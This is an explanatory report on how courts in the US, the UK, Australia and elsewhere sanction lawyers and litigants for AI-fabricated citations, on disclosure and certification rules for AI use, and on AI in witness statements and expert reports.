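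Courts are also barring lawyers from practice more often. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, five days before the order in *Withers*. Judge Aycock had already required another Mississippi lawyer to pay over $20,000 the previous December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025).

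The trend in sanctions is uneven. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh only $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. The brief challenged earlier sanctions of about $33,000 against a colleague and their firm, and she won that challenge before the court fined her. Judge Aycock noted in June that courts in the Fifth Circuit still have no uniform framework for setting these penalties.

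### Who has to answer

Responsibility is easiest to assign to the drafter. Judge Aycock held that the two lawyers who had written the briefs in *Withers* bore more responsibility than the two who had only signed them, and only the drafters received the two-year ban.

Courts have treated local counsel differently from case to case. Courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with one who knows the local rules, and some local lawyers treat the role as a formality. In *Couvrette*, the judge had warned local counsel to participate meaningfully. He did not, and had to pay 15% of the opponents' fees on the disputed briefs, more than $14,000. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received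 the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

A lawyer's superiors and firm may also have to pay. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, an Alabama judge removed both the lawyer and the firm from the case and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees. Judges seem more willing to spare a firm that took precautions. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* describes a state case in which the judge penalised the lawyer but not the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes what appears to be the same case, and reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had an AI policy and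 had trained more than 200 employees.

Supervisors can't shift the blame to staff. In *Farris*, a staff member had run the drafting software, but the Sixth Circuit removed Steven Howe from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

It is harder to decide how much responsibility clients bear, because most don't know how their lawyers write briefs. The client in *Flycatcher* lost by default because of the lawyer's conduct. In *Couvrette*, there was evidence that one of the plaintiffs had helped produce the fake citations, so the judge had a better reason to dismiss the claims. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, New York's first appellate ruling on the subject, the court sanctioned both lawyer and client. A homeowner's lawyer had cited at least 23 invented cases across five filings. The judges fined the lawyer $5,000 for the citations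 and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. They also fined the homeowner $2,500 for the appeal, partly because some of the papers seemed to have come from him (Rovini, 2026, *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*).

Judges have also started to blame opponents who fail to notice false citations. The California judges in *Noland* found the appeal frivolous but refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently learned of the fabrications from the court. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over custody of a dog, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer missed them and put them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed, and the appeal judges agreed that the ruling relied on fake cases but held that he had given up the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted it. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on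 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports both cases and quotes Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, who calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

Wilkinson's objection is strongest where the opponent has signed nothing false. Torres's lawyer had drafted an order containing the fake cases, so the appeal judges could rely on an ordinary breach of duty. Refusing fees, as in *Noland*, is an intermediate case, because the lawyers lose money they might have received but pay no penalty.

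Self-represented litigants are subject to Rule 11, but judges are gentler with them. New York state judges have not been imposing large fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Damien Charlotin's database shows the same pattern. The 50 latest entries in a November 2025 copy included 24 decisions about lawyers and 24 about self-represented litigants. Judges ordered six of the lawyers to pay, in amounts as high as $28,000. Only one of the decisions about self-represented litigants imposed a financial penalty, of $100, and ten ended in a warning.

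The sample is small, and some judges were still waiting for an explanation. Leniency also has limits. A federal judge in Mississippi made a man suing Amazon without a lawyer pay the company's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. Other people's false citations can also harm people without lawyers. A Connecticut judge who fined a lawyer $500 in November 2025 observed that the unrepresented opponent could not have been expected to catch the fakes.

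### What owning up changes

Chief Judge Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have paid less than $2,500 if she had been candid. In her first reply to the judges, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When asked which versions, she named several legal websites. The judges checked those sites' summaries of the cases in her brief and found none of the false quotations. In June 2025, a magistrate judge in Texas had told Hersh in another case that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine next time.

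Lawyers who admitted their errors often fared better. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two invented cases promptly acknowledged them and took corrective steps that satisfied the judge. The Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 fine and a disciplinary referral on Kusmin Amarsingh, who admitted using AI to draft a brief with several invented cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). By contrast, the lawyers in *Couvrette* offered a correction only if the other side pursued sanctions. Irion and Egli told the Sixth Circuit that its order to explain was void because a clerk had signed it.

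These comparisons don't isolate the effect of candour, because the lawyers who admitted their errors had often made fewer of them. *Green Building* involved two invented cases, and *Couvrette* involved 23 false citations and quotations. *Fletcher* is better evidence, because the judges said what they would have done if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

An apology doesn't always spare a lawyer from sanctions. All four lawyers in *Withers* apologised at the hearing and still lost the case. Kathleen Wilson, who had drafted Withers's brief, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Aycock did not believe her. Wilson's local counsel had since checked every citation in their side's filings and reported further errors to the court. The judge gave Wilson little or no credit for this because she had not done the work herself.

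A correction also has to fix the problem. The lawyer in Brinsa's account learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a serious problem in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had grown to 2,334 matters by late November 2026. Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

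Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore omits errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Coverage also depends on how accessible a country's rulings are. In October 2026 the United States accounted for 1,492 of 2,184 cases, or 68%, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal AI vendor. Charlotin attributes the strong US coverage to easier access to court information.

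Some entries may not involve AI. Charlotin records that the judge in *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* eventually accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had caused the errors. Lee (2026) warns that his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* also includes suspected and disputed uses of AI. He provisionally classes 64% of its 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms.

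*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, is the most detailed look at which lawyers get caught. It examines the 114 US cases involving lawyers that Charlotin had recorded by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices she identified, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

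Pfefferkorn's figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. She describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so their lawyers would make up much of any list of lawyers, and she doesn't compare her figures with their share of court work. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before filing. Pfefferkorn had to guess the size of some firms.

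### Whether sanctions deter

The yearly figures suggest that sanctions have failed. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that Charlotin's count of US cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 668 by 27 July, more than double the previous year's pace.

But the number of recorded cases depends on more than how careful people are. Roughly,

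$$N = A \times e \times d$$

where *N* is the number of recorded cases, *A* the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *e* the share of those that reach a court with a false citation, and *d* the share of false citations that a judge notices and writes about. Sanctions are meant to lower *e*. If *A* and *d* together grew faster than *N*, then *e* fell and the sanctions may have been working. Both have probably grown, since more people use AI and judges now look for these errors.

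*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells legal software, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 42,000. That rate includes cases in which nobody used AI and misses false citations that went unnoticed, so it is a poor measure of the risk that an AI-assisted brief contains a false citation.

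Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Elrod's remark that the problem was getting worse dates from February, in the quarter with the most cases. Some of the decline reflects delay, because rulings can take weeks to reach the database. By late November the first three quarters alone contained 1,273 cases, nine more than Demir had reported in October for the whole year, but nine cases are too few to explain the fall from 435 to 376.

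Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for the fall. That is plausible, though Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than GPT-4o models when it had no legal database to consult. Sanctions could also have contributed. Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants could help separate the two explanations. If better software is the cause, the fall should appear in both groups, whereas sanctions should mainly affect lawyers, since courts rarely sanction self-represented litigants. The published quarterly totals do not separate the groups.

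Courts impose no financial penalty on most people caught filing false citations. Langham's figures show financial penalties in 97 of the 524 US cases in 2025 (about 19%) and in 58 of the 668 up to July 2026 (about 9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Part of this drop is probably temporary, since judges had not finished with the newer cases. Most fines in both years were below $5,000 or not far above it, and only six exceeded $50,000, so the six-figure orders that make the news are rare.

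Some lawyers have kept filing false citations after being caught. On 20 January 2026 Wilson appeared before Judge Aycock to explain her invented cases. In March she filed two more documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. In *LeTennier*, the lawyer cited more than half of the invented cases after learning of the problem. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one with four in 30 days. These examples overstate how often sanctions fail, because lawyers who stop after a first penalty do not appear in the records again.

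Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. Even that would not affect most of the cases, because people without lawyers account for about 60% of the US cases recorded in 2026, and they are unlikely to keep track of the sanctions that courts impose on lawyers.

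## Disclosure to the court: declaring AI use or certifying accuracy

Besides sanctioning people who file false citations, many courts try to prevent such filings with rules on what lawyers and self-represented litigants must tell the judge when they file. Some rules require filers to say whether they used AI, while others require them only to confirm that their citations are correct.

### Five kinds of rule

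The rules for briefs, pleadings and other documents in which a party argues its case fall into five kinds. The table gives the key words of one example of each. The wording for Texas and Pennsylvania and the description of Singapore's guidance come from *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report published in February 2026 by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) gives the Council's final position.

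| What the filer must do | Example | Key words | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare AI use | Northern District of Texas, local civil rules | A brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page" | Rules dated September 2024 |
| Declare the tool and the passages | Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | "identify the specific tool used and how it was used" | Order of 15 May 2025 |
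| Certify accuracy, whatever the tool | Florida Rule 2.515 | "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Answer if the court asks | Singapore's guide for court users | A court user "may be asked to declare" compliance with the guide | Current in February 2026 |
| Meet existing duties | Civil Justice Council, England and Wales | Regulation "should remain with legal representatives and their professional regulators" | Recommended in October 2026 |

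In the Northern District of Texas, the basic duty is to disclose AI use in one line on the first page, though a judge may order the party to identify the parts that AI wrote. Judge Arteaga requires filers to identify those parts from the start and to certify that they have verified every citation. His order applies only to his cases, so a lawyer with two cases in the same courthouse may have to follow two different rules.

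Florida had a similar patchwork of AI orders from several circuit courts until May 2026. *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced them with a one-sentence certification that applies to everyone who signs a filing, including lawyers and people representing themselves. If a judge finds the certification untrue, the judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal after hearing from the signer. A companion order overrode the local disclosure requirements, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

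Under the Florida wording, signers vouch that a document has good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the clause on authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who checks carefully and misses an invented case has therefore made a false statement to the court, and has to hope that the judge chooses not to punish it. The requirement that authorities be "accurately cited" is plainly breached when a case is not at the page given, but less clearly when a real case doesn't support the argument, which is a common error in Charlotin's database. A Florida judge might have to deal with that error under the older "good grounds" clause.

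Filers in Singapore do not have to volunteer information about their AI use. Similarly, the October 2025 guidance for English judges says that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not usually mention it, but that judges may ask them to confirm that they have checked their research. It also suggests asking self-represented litigants what checks they have made when a document looks as if a chatbot wrote it. The Sixth Circuit judges in *Farris* did something similar without any AI rule, after a file name made them suspicious.

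The Civil Justice Council's final report left that position largely alone. It rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in pleadings, skeleton arguments (written briefs) and other advocacy documents, and a duty to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The Council did recommend declarations for witnesses and experts. For lawyers, it wants a new practice direction, procedural instructions that would restate their duties and the penalties for misusing AI. The rule committee still has to write it. The Council also did not recommend making parties ask permission to use AI, according to Carolino (2026) in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

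New York's courts have made the same idea a binding rule. Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to ensure their papers contain no fabricated material. Individual judges may still add requirements (Paykin, 2026, *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*), so New York lawyers have less certainty than Florida lawyers.

### Proposals, refusals and a new federal rule

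Many American rules combine the two approaches by requiring a certificate of accuracy only where AI was used. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued an early such order in May 2023. Lawyers had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had verified any text it generated.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for every brief. Many of the lawyers who commented called it unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse for misconduct. That warning was later relevant in *Fletcher*, where the court was able to fine Heather Hersh under its existing powers, but her existing duties had not stopped her from filing fabricated quotations. A certificate might have made her check them, or she might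 have signed it even though it was untrue.

By contrast, the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and neighbouring states, posted a rule on 20 November 2026 requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, judges will be able to treat an issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose costs.

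The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on Reuters reporting, includes his explanation and describes the rule as the first of its kind among the 13 federal appeals courts. The September draft required only people who had used AI to certify. Under such a rule, signing the certificate also discloses AI use.

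Like the Fifth Circuit's, that draft covered legal analysis as well as citations. In the Texas Lawbook, appellate lawyer David Coale objected to that part of the Fifth Circuit's text. He pointed out that every case has a loser whose analysis the court rejects, and that courts deal with this by ruling against the loser. It is hard to see how a judge could decide that an argument was inaccurate, and so punishable, rather than just wrong.

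A uniform federal rule looks further off. On 29 May 2026, the day after the Florida decision, Patricia Barksdale, a federal judge in Florida, asked the judiciary's rule-makers to add Florida's wording to Rule 11. Two judges in her district had issued their own AI orders in the previous two months. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* reports that her request was pending before the advisory committee on civil rules that summer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's AI rulemaking in general as stuck on concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

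Other places are moving in different directions:

- New York's Assembly Bill 8546, pending in July 2026, would require a separate affidavit with every AI-assisted paper, disclosing the use and certifying that a person had verified the content. It would apply on top of Part 161, which requires no disclosure.
- In Texas, Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock has said that the state supreme court will discuss a complete ban on AI in legal proceedings, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).
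- Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration since December 2023, but only where generative AI created content in the document. It revised the notice in May 2024.
- Connecticut's judges adopted a verification requirement for AI-produced citations and evidence in June 2026, with penalties that can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
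- A committee that advises Pennsylvania's supreme court was weighing a verification rule in November, as Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, reports.

Paykin cites a February 2024 count that found about 16% of federal trial judges had issued some kind of AI order, and says that most have since narrowed or abandoned theirs. He gives no figures for that second claim, and it does not fit well with other evidence. The UNC librarians wrote in February 2026 that a growing number of judges were issuing orders, and Cherokee County's judges adopted their disclosure rule that October. It does seem clear that courts writing rules for a whole state or circuit have recently tended to ask about verification, while individual judges and counties still add disclosure requirements.

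### Why ask about AI at all?

The argument for making filers declare AI use has four premises: AI text is more likely to contain false citations, readers can't tell which text is AI-generated, a judge who knows which text is AI-generated can check it for errors, and filers will declare AI use honestly.

An unchecked AI draft does carry extra risk, because models still invent some of their citations, while people rarely invent cases, although they do misquote and misread them. But somebody may or may not have checked the document before it reaches the judge. If a lawyer has read every case in her AI-drafted brief, it may well be safer than a brief that a colleague typed from old notes. Judges want to know whether anyone checked the document, and AI use is only a rough proxy for that.

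Coale called AI-detection software "notoriously inaccurate" while the Fifth Circuit's proposal was pending. But a reader can look up a cited case without knowing who or what wrote the sentence. The opposing lawyers in *Mata* found the fake cases with ordinary databases. The difficulty of spotting AI text therefore matters only where looking everything up takes too much work. Invented cases are quickly becoming easier to catch, given that the GPT-5 agent in Liu and colleagues' test caught every one. A court could run such a checker on all filings without asking anyone about AI, provided that a person reviewed its false alarms. Misstated holdings are harder to find, so a reliable hint about where to look would save a clerk considerable time.

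Whether a declaration gives such a hint depends partly on what the judge would do without it. Judge Willie Epps of Missouri told a conference in autumn 2026 that he and his staff now read filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms" (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, published by the legal software company Everlaw). A judge who checks every filing doesn't need to know which ones involved AI, but a judge with time to check only one in ten might gain a lot from knowing.

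### What a judge learns when most filings declare AI

Suppose that, among 1,000 filings, 6% of the AI-assisted ones and 1% of the others contain a false citation. These rates are made up for illustration. Suppose also, for now, that everyone who used AI says so.

| | 100 filings declare AI | 900 filings declare AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared filings with a false citation | 6 of 100 | 54 of 900 |
| Undeclared filings with a false citation | 9 of 900 | 1 of 100 |
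| All filings with a false citation | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |
| Risk of a declared filing compared with the average | 4 times | 1.09 times |

When 100 of 1,000 filings carry a declaration, a judge who checks only those finds 6 of the 15 bad filings with a tenth of the work of checking them all. When 900 carry one, she finds 54 of the 55 bad filings but saves only a tenth of the work.

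This doesn't depend much on the made-up rates. If a share *a* of filings carry a declaration, and those filings are *r* times as risky as the rest, then a declared filing's risk relative to the average is

$$\frac{r}{a\,r + (1 - a)} \;<\; \frac{1}{a}$$

With *a* at 0.9, the ratio can't exceed 1.11 however dangerous AI drafting is, so a declaration that nearly everyone makes does little to distinguish one filer from another.

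At that stage the filings without a declaration become the informative ones. In the table, their risk of containing false citations is 1%, against an average of 5.5%, so a judge might reasonably check them less closely. That works only if filers are honest, and a few dishonest ones are enough to reverse the result. Suppose that six of the 54 filers whose AI drafts contain false citations don't declare their AI use. There are then 106 undeclared filings, seven of them with false citations (6.6%), and 894 declared filings, 48 of them with false citations (5.4%). The judge would then be checking the riskier group less closely.

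There is only anecdotal evidence on whether one in nine of them would stay silent. Hersh did not mention AI in her first reply to the Fifth Circuit, Irion and Egli refused to tell the Sixth Circuit whether they had used it, and Howe volunteered nothing until the judges asked. These people had been careless enough to get caught, and none of them was breaking an AI disclosure rule, so they are a poor guide to how filers in general would respond to one. Neither the Florida justices nor the Civil Justice Council's interim report cited any figures on compliance, though the Council accepted that self-represented litigants might ignore a requirement to declare AI use.

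A lawyer who expects a judge to trust a brief less if it declares AI use has a reason not to declare it, and a stronger reason if nobody has checked the brief. It is uncertain how much a declaration reduces judges' trust, but any reduction affects only the filers who make one.

### What a declaration might do anyway

Even if judges learn little, having to make a declaration could change what filers do. A lawyer who must sign a page stating that a person has read every cited case may go and read them. The effect depends on when and how the rule makes her sign. According to Yeary (2026), Judge Olvera of the Southern District of Texas wants a certificate at the outset of a case, before most of the briefs exist. In Florida, the statement attaches automatically to the signature, so a busy lawyer may never think about it.

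Judge Nina Wang's order in Colorado seems better designed. Since December 2025 she has required every filing to include a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft it. In *Withers*, two local lawyers signed briefs without knowing that the out-of-state drafters had used AI. A certificate like Wang's would at least have disclosed this to them.

Still, the reminder comes from having to sign something specific at the time of filing, and a certificate of accuracy requires that too. It also covers lawyers who misquote cases without using AI. Reminders don't always work, however. Kathleen Wilson filed more invented cases two months after Judge Aycock had questioned her about the earlier ones.

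The case for declarations is stronger for people without lawyers, who now account for most of the recorded US matters. Judges can't rely on professional duties with them, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. The Civil Justice Council's interim report acknowledged that a declaration "would at least alert the court" to the possibility of fictitious material. A court form could do more by asking whether the person used a chatbot, explaining the problem in two sentences, and saying where to look up a case for free. But people may read the question as a prohibition and give up the only legal help they have. The Council was wary of discouraging AI use for this reason, and its final report asked for guidance for self-represented litigants as a matter of urgency.

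A declaration rule also makes concealment punishable, but courts can usually punish the conduct they care about without one. In *Whiting* and in Nebraska's *State v. Smith*, judges acted against lawyers without deciding whether AI had produced the false citations. In *Fletcher*, Hersh's evasive answers made her penalty worse. A declaration rule mostly adds a penalty for filing an accurate brief without a declaration, and to impose it a court must first find out which software the author used.

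Coale expected that inquiry to cause side disputes. He described a Tennessee case, *Jones v. Bain Capital*, in which one side complained that the other had misused the double-spacing setting in its word processor. Lawyers who argue over line spacing in the hope of getting an opponent's brief struck out will also argue over AI use, and their evidence would often be a report from unreliable detection software.

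The New York bill has the opposite problem. As Paykin points out, it contains no penalty of its own. A lawyer who swears a false affidavit risks prosecution for perjury, but one who omits the affidavit doesn't, so the bill favors the filers it most needs to reach.

Beyond individual cases, declarations would give a rough count of the filings people prepare with AI. Nobody knows that number now, which makes it hard to tell whether sanctions are working. The count would be too low because it would miss filings by people who didn't declare their AI use. A court could get a similar figure from an anonymous survey with less trouble.

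On balance, lawyers should certify accuracy with each filing, and judges should ask about AI when something looks wrong. A question about AI on the form is worth trying for self-represented litigants, because the explanation beside it could help them even if the judge ignores the answer.

### Three hard cases

A rule about AI use has to define AI. The UNC librarians found that many judges' orders say "AI" where they mean generative AI. Lexis and Westlaw have used other kinds of AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer told to disclose any use of AI may have to disclose every search. The New York bill defines generative AI to include any technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Paykin reads it as covering predictive text, the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable, and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. Under that definition, almost every filing would need the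 affidavit as soon as the law took effect, which is the case in the right-hand column of the table above.

Narrower definitions also leave some cases unclear. Suppose a lawyer asks the AI tool inside Westlaw which decisions support her argument, reads them all, and writes the brief herself. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, from California, counts systems that write new text as generative AI even if they have access to proprietary databases, so it covers the tool but not an ordinary list of search results. But it is unclear whether she has "prepared" a brief using the tool, in the words of the Texas rule. A 2024 New York City Bar opinion says that lawyers need not disclose the routine AI in Westlaw, Lexis or Microsoft Word. The Civil Justice Council's working group could not agree on whether to worry about research software at all.

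The same difficulty affects rules on how to check AI text. Judge Olvera requires a person to check it against print volumes or "traditional legal databases". A Gray County court in Texas goes further and asks for a non-AI source and a human checker with a Texas law licence. Major legal databases without AI are getting hard to find, and a self-represented litigant could not meet the licence requirement if it were taken literally.

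Coale asked whether a lawyer still "uses" AI if she rewrites its draft and keeps only a few of its words. Judge Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, covers language that AI drafted "even if later edited by a human". That makes sense, because rewriting the prose doesn't remove a false citation, as Howe's brief in *Farris* showed. Arteaga's order is harder to follow for a rewritten brief, since it calls for the exact portions that contain generated content, and most sentences would mix the AI's wording with the lawyer's.

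In the last case, the lawyer writes the brief and asks a chatbot to find its weak points. Canada's Federal Court exempts tools that "critique content already created by a human". The exemption is reasonable if the chatbot says that the argument on page four is hard to follow. But if it suggests citing *Bryant v. State*, an invented case, and she does, the exemption still applies because it depends on who wrote the sentences.

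The next table shows how five rules seem to treat the three cases. Several entries are guesses because the drafters didn't address the case. The research entry for Judge Wang's order is based on a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which lists the order as covering both research and drafting.

| Must the filer declare or certify AI use? | Westlaw's AI, for research only | AI draft, rewritten by a person | AI criticism of a person's draft |
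|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Federal Court of Canada | Probably not | Probably | No |
| New York bill A.8546 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | No | No | No |

A definition of AI use based on the risk would cover any document containing an authority, quotation or description of a case that the software supplied or altered, regardless of how much of the text it wrote. The Westlaw research would then count, the rewritten draft would count if any of its citations survived, and the criticism would count only if the lawyer took a citation from it. But research tools of this kind are becoming ordinary. If most lawyers find their cases with them, most briefs will carry the declaration, and judges will learn little from it. Florida's judges don't need a definition of AI use, since under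 their rule an invented case is a breach wherever it came from.

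## AI in witness statements and expert reports

A witness's account is harder to check than a case citation. An invented case in a brief is false whether a person or an AI wrote it, and anyone with a good legal database can find that out. But if a warehouse worker states that a forklift reversed without sounding its alarm, no search will show whether she remembers that. Her statement has value because she was there, so the judge needs to know whether the words are hers.

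Judges often read a witness's statement before hearing from the witness. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* explains that in Northern Ireland's industrial tribunals, for example, witnesses usually adopt a written statement as their evidence and then face questions on it. Hesitations and gaps in a statement are clues to how well the witness remembers. Suppose a witness types "I think it was maybe nine, it was dark" and asks a chatbot to make this clearer. The chatbot might return "At approximately 9 p.m., in poor visibility", which reads better but removes the witness's doubt about the time.

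AI text can also make witnesses seem to corroborate each other. Suppose each witness reports the colour of a traffic light correctly 80% of the time. If two independent witnesses both say it was red, that is 0.8²/0.2² = 16 times as likely when the light was red as when it was green. If a model copied the detail from the first statement into the second, and the second witness signed without thinking about it, the second statement adds nothing and the ratio is only 0.8/0.2 = 4. The statements could look the same in either case.

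### Rules for witnesses and experts

New South Wales has one of the strictest rules. Its Supreme Court issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 28 January 2025, effective 3 February (NSW Government Gazette, 2025). Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference, or to rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must state that AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may seek the court's permission (leave) to use AI for specific purposes, according to Mondaq's *Generative AI and a New Era of Legal Technology Governance*.

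Experts in New South Wales need the court's leave before they use AI to draft any part of a report. Those who get leave must identify the parts that involved AI and keep a record of how they used the tool, including the prompts. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted the same rules from the same day, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* did so from 12 January 2026.

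The Civil Justice Council's October 2026 recommendations for England and Wales are less strict. Witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. Experts would disclose any AI tool that had generated or influenced the substance of their report, in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. The table compares these recommendations with the rules in three other places.

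| Place | Witness of fact | Expert | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | States that AI did not generate the content | Needs leave to use AI for any part of the report | In force since 3 February 2025 |
| Ireland, High Court | Declares that AI did not generate or rephrase the substance | Makes a separate declaration about the substance | In force since 1 September 2026 |
| Northern Ireland, civil courts | Makes a declaration about AI | Makes a declaration about AI | In force from 6 January 2027 |
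| England and Wales | Declares that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance | Discloses AI that has | Recommended in October 2026 |
| Victoria | Verifies that the statement is accurate and represents their view | Follows an updated code of conduct | Recommended |

The Irish wording comes from DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142 took effect 1st September 2026*. The Victorian Law Reform Commission proposed the approach in the last row. Keers writes in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* that the direction neither bans AI nor requires permission.

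### Why the Council looks at the result

The Council's working group said its focus was on "the result of such use", rather than on the use itself or the tool, Legal Futures reports. Its aim was to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words. A list of tools would not show whether they had, because one witness might dictate her account to software that types what she says, while another asks the same software to write the account for her. A rule about tools would also need constant updating and, like declarations in briefs, would face the problem of defining AI.

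Experts get different treatment from witnesses of fact because others can often test an expert's opinion by repeating the work. An accountant who used AI to estimate lost profits can hand over the figures and the method, and the other side's accountant can repeat the calculation. A witness's memory cannot be checked this way, and once a chatbot has suggested a detail, even the witness may not be able to separate it from what she saw.

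The word "influenced" is a problem because it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to lawyers in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. For example, a manager might read an AI summary of 400 old emails before describing a negotiation. She then writes every word herself, but the summary has affected which events she remembers to mention.

Another problem is who signs the declaration. The Council first proposed, in February, that litigators declare they had not used AI to prepare trial witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. Under the final version, the witness makes the declaration. But if a solicitor's assistant ran interview notes through a chatbot, the witness may not know, like the local lawyers in *Withers*. A declaration from both the witness and whoever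 drafted the statement would close this gap.

### Experts who relied on AI

In the best-known case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general defended a state law restricting election deepfakes and submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting. He said that he had probably left "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to himself, and that the model had treated it as an instruction to supply a reference.

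In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one, although she did not think Hancock had meant to deceive anyone. She also suggested that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* presents the case as a warning to other experts.

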